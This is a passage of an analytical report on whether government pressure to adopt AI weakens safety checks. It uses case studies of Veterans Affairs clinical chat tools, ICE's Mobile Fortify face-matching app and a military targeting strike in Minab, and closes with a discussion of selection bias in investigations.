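Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reviewed 43 studies and asked 21 experts to criticise their list of the problems that data cause for governments adopting AI. They labelled the 13 problems on the final list with the three kinds of institutional pressure. Their examples of coercive pressure include data protection law and procurement rules. In this literature, "coercive pressure" can therefore mean an order to be careful or an order to hurry, and a study that finds an effect of it may be describing rules that slow adoption.

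None of the four studies measured the quality of risk assessments. Madan and Ashok measured opinions about benefits, Jia and colleagues measured intentions, and the two reviews classified what earlier researchers had reported. Wirtschafter's interviews with federal employees covered what slows adoption. The surveys can show that people feel pressure and that it sometimes accompanies enthusiasm for AI, but they provide no evidence on whether that pressure weakens checks.

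Researchers could fairly easily ask about the missing link. They could survey people who review AI systems about the last one they handled: whether it had a launch date when the review began, how many hours they spent on it, and whether their findings changed the system or the date. Reviewers might be reluctant to admit that their work made no difference, but anonymity would reduce that problem, and researchers could check some answers against the files.

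### Clinical chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Inspectors can examine the files without a reviewer's permission. A link between pressure and a missing check is classed here as *documented* if officials inside the programme describe it or it appears in the programme's records, *alleged* if critics claim it, and *absent* if the public record contains neither.

The best-documented case comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. It gives its clinicians two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which they may use with patients' health information. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an internal watchdog with legal powers to investigate, began a national review of these tools in October 2025. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave an early warning in January, and its *Review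 of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) presented the full findings in June.

The pressure began with OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which told agencies to cut bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation. In interviews, VA leaders said they had prioritised quick access over safeguards they thought impractical. One AI leader said the guidance was to minimise unnecessary oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The quoted phrase is close to OMB's wording on who should accept risk. But the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risk, so the leaders had followed its instruction to cut bureaucracy much more closely than its requirement for safeguards.

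VA did not label either chat tool high-impact, so nobody had to test them for clinical work, assess their impact or monitor them. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and held individual users responsible. The inspectors thought the comparison was flawed because search engines find existing pages, while chat tools write new text, including draft entries for patients' medical records.

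Clinicians were using the tools for this kind of work. VA could not measure how often, but staff had uploaded 135 prompts (written instructions for the AI) to an internal sharing application. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. No one centrally reviewed the prompts, although a prompt's wording can affect how many errors the output contains.

By contrast, VA labelled a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, high-impact and applied the safeguards, including testing and monitoring. Ambient AI Scribe listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the note. It was still a pilot when the inspectors reviewed it, while all VA staff had access to Copilot Chat.

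This is close to the cleanest study design, which compares systems within one organisation under the same rules. VA had people who knew how to apply the safeguards, so a simple lack of skill cannot explain why the chat tools had none. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of pressure. VA built or bought the Scribe for a medical purpose, while the chat tools, as one of its AI leaders pointed out, "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions." An honest official could have put the two in different categories without any push for speed. Copilot may need no special checks as an office assistant in an Energy Department laboratory, but it is riskier when a doctor uses it to summarise a patient's history.

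The inspectors found no recorded harm from AI, but VA's records were very unlikely to show any. Staff report medical errors and near misses to a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and a search of it for any mention of AI found nothing. The system had no category for AI, and VA had no way to tell which medical records AI had helped to write. If a doctor gives the wrong dose because an AI summary left out a kidney condition, the report will probably describe only a dosing error. The patient safety centre's AI lead told the inspectors that identifying AI's role was "very tricky".

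That centre had asked in 2025 for an AI category in the reporting system, which VA shares with the military, but got no formal decision. Its AI lead had also tried to contact the people distributing the tools, and reported one meeting. The check existed and staff wanted to do it, but it was not connected to the decision to deploy.

To judge how serious the risk was, the inspectors relied on a published study of AI that summarises clinical text. It found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning that they could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. About 0.7% of the output was therefore both invented and potentially dangerous. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. Although these rates are low for any one sentence, they would add up to many errors in a hospital system that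 produces a great many notes. They may not apply to VA's tools, which the inspectors did not test.

VA OIG concluded that leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers to AI adoption "influenced oversight decisions", and the leaders described this reasoning themselves. The extent of that influence is less certain. The leaders whom inspectors interviewed had a reason to attribute an unpopular choice to White House orders. Two small teams also shared responsibility for AI in health care without a formal arrangement between them, so coordination with the safety centre might have been poor however quickly VA adopted AI. The inspectors did not examine how VA had checked comparable software before 2025.

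There is also a case for what VA did. If clinicians have no approved chat tool, some will paste patients' details into a public one. Quick access to a tool that protects those details may have reduced that risk while creating another. But VA could have released the tools for letters and meeting notes first, and kept them out of medical records until somebody had tested them there.

VA started to respond after the January warning, before the full report came out. It gave the patient safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre began arranging an AI category for error reports. VA has promised rules on clinical use of general-purpose chat tools, including tests before deployment, by April 2027, 15 months after the warning. The tools are already in use, and the inspectors did not recommend suspending them in the meantime.

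The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They reported that this use was not high-impact because they checked the output against the originals and did not base decisions mainly on it. OPM made the same argument about hiring, but it is convincing here because checking the source was already the inspectors' job.

### Four tools that VA pulled back

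The same department provides the closest example of a check that held systems back despite the push. According to FedScoop, it retired or moved back to pre-deployment four high-impact uses around the April 2026 deadline. The Labor Department likewise said it had stopped any high-impact uses that fell short.

If the VA tools went out of use, the rule did what a substantive check should do. But neither department published the test results, so it is unclear whether a tool failed a test or its owners decided it was not worth the paperwork. A tool's recorded stage can also change while its use stays mostly the same, as may have happened with ICE's licence plate reader. VA, at least, had little reason to withdraw four tools for show, because it could have filled in their safeguard fields as it did for the other 90.

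At about the same time, VA withdrew four systems labelled high-impact and left two unlabelled ones running with patients' information. Both groups were subject to the same department leaders, orders and general shortage of staff. They were treated differently because of the label, and the department's own AI officials decided which systems received it. VA had the fullest public records of any agency in April, but they could not have revealed the problem with the chat tools, because the safeguard questions did not apply to those tools.

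### Homeland Security's face-matching app

Immigration officers use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people's faces or fingerprints in the street and match them against government databases. CBP developed the app and had mainly used such technology at ports of entry, but ICE uses the app inside the country. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates the first public report to 26 June 2025, when the news site 404 Media published a leaked email telling ICE's enforcement and removal staff to use the app on people they could not identify.

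Two sets of checks applied, and the older one concerns privacy. Officials first write a short threshold analysis to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. In a joint letter of November 2025, EPIC (2025) and other campaign groups wrote that ICE had never done a full assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify, although the threshold analysis stated that one was required. Privacy officials treated the threshold analysis as enough.

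The newer set comes from M-25-21. According to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants*, CBP reported "sufficient monitoring protocols" for the app in the department's AI inventory, while ICE reported that its own were still in progress and that it would identify potential impacts in an assessment it had not yet completed. The app was already in use. ICE described itself as a beneficiary of CBP's contract with the vendor, NEC, rather than a direct customer. This is the kind of divided authority that Frimpong warned about.

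ICE could reply that the minimum practices were not due until April 2026, but the department posted no update by then.

The department may also have removed a check before the app became public. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*, EPIC alleges that Homeland Security withdrew its privacy policy for mobile apps, and that the department's website has described the policy as archived since about 25 February 2025. The policy limited the personal information that the apps could collect and set out who had to authorise exceptions. In a July 2026 complaint, EPIC (2026) alleges that the government also rescinded a 2023 directive on face recognition. These are one side's claims in litigation. If a court accepts them, the department will have reduced the rules that officials had to follow, and an auditor comparing the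 app with the rules in force would find fewer violations than a year earlier.

People cannot decline a scan by ICE's facial recognition app, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens, according to an internal document obtained by 404 Media and described in *You Can't Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. A full privacy assessment might have shortened that period or made officials justify it in public. But agencies write their own assessments, so it might equally have approved everything.

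The missing assessment did not slow the technology's spread. In June 2026, Anderson's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* reported on a plan to give it to local police. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* found that ICE's privacy office had again marked a threshold analysis "sufficient currently" and covered the new version for three years under assessments written for other systems. Having accepted a thin review for one app, officials could use it as the model for the next.

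The link to pressure is only alleged, and critics mostly describe pressure to arrest and deport people, not to adopt AI. A department in a hurry to make arrests might skip the review of any useful tool, with or without AI. None of the documents that journalists and campaigners have described connects the missing assessment to a target for adopting AI. Techdirt also writes that, before President Trump's second term, the two agencies were already putting technology into use ahead of the privacy paperwork. This is evidence of earlier neglect, and Techdirt is very hostile to the administration, so it has no wish to excuse the current officials.

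### The school strike in Minab

The American military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

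Press reports citing American officials give three causes: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. These lead to different conclusions about safety checks. If the database still listed the school as a military building, a human analyst with the same file might have made the same mistake. If somebody raised a warning and nobody acted on it, a check existed but failed at the last step. Over-reliance on AI would mean people treated the system's output as already verified.

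Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic, whose model Claude the system reportedly used, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and its chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. A human decision is a weak safeguard if the human has little time. A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how much time anyone had, because many teams worked at once and could have prepared some targets long before.

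The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public record does not yet link the strike to adoption pressure. Hegseth's order to speed up military AI came seven weeks before the war. A connection is possible, but seven weeks is a short time to change how a large military checks its targets. A published investigation could settle whether anyone shortened or waived a test of the system, and who authorised it.

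### Why investigators mostly find failures

People start investigations because something has gone wrong or they suspect it has. Suppose a government runs 200 AI systems and has checked 40 of them badly. Eight of those 40 fail in public, as do four of the 160 well-checked systems. Investigators who examine all 12 failures will find that two-thirds of the failed systems were badly checked, although only a fifth of all the government's systems were.

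The effect of pressure is even harder to judge from such cases. Every American civilian agency has been under the same orders to adopt AI since April 2025, so the orders apply both to systems that fail and to those that work well and are never investigated. Finding the orders in a case file is little evidence that they contributed to a failure unless, as at VA, someone in the programme gives them as a reason for what was left out.

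Successful checks tend to leave little to investigate. If a tester stops a tool before launch, there are no injured patients, leaked emails or lawsuits, and the agency may never announce that the tool existed. VA's four withdrawn tools are publicly known only because the department had already listed them as deployed and reporters compared the two inventories.

Secrecy hides failures as well as successes, which biases the cases in the other direction. Journalists obtained the Mobile Fortify documents through public records requests and leaks, which are much less likely to produce documents about a targeting system. The investigated cases therefore come disproportionately from organisations with strong watchdogs, and a department with a diligent inspector general can look worse than one that publishes nothing.

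The VA review is probably the least distorted of the three. Its inspectors examined a type of tool across the whole hospital system rather than a single accident, and they reported finding no recorded harm. But they still had to choose a subject, and inspectors seldom spend eight months on one where they expect to find no problems.
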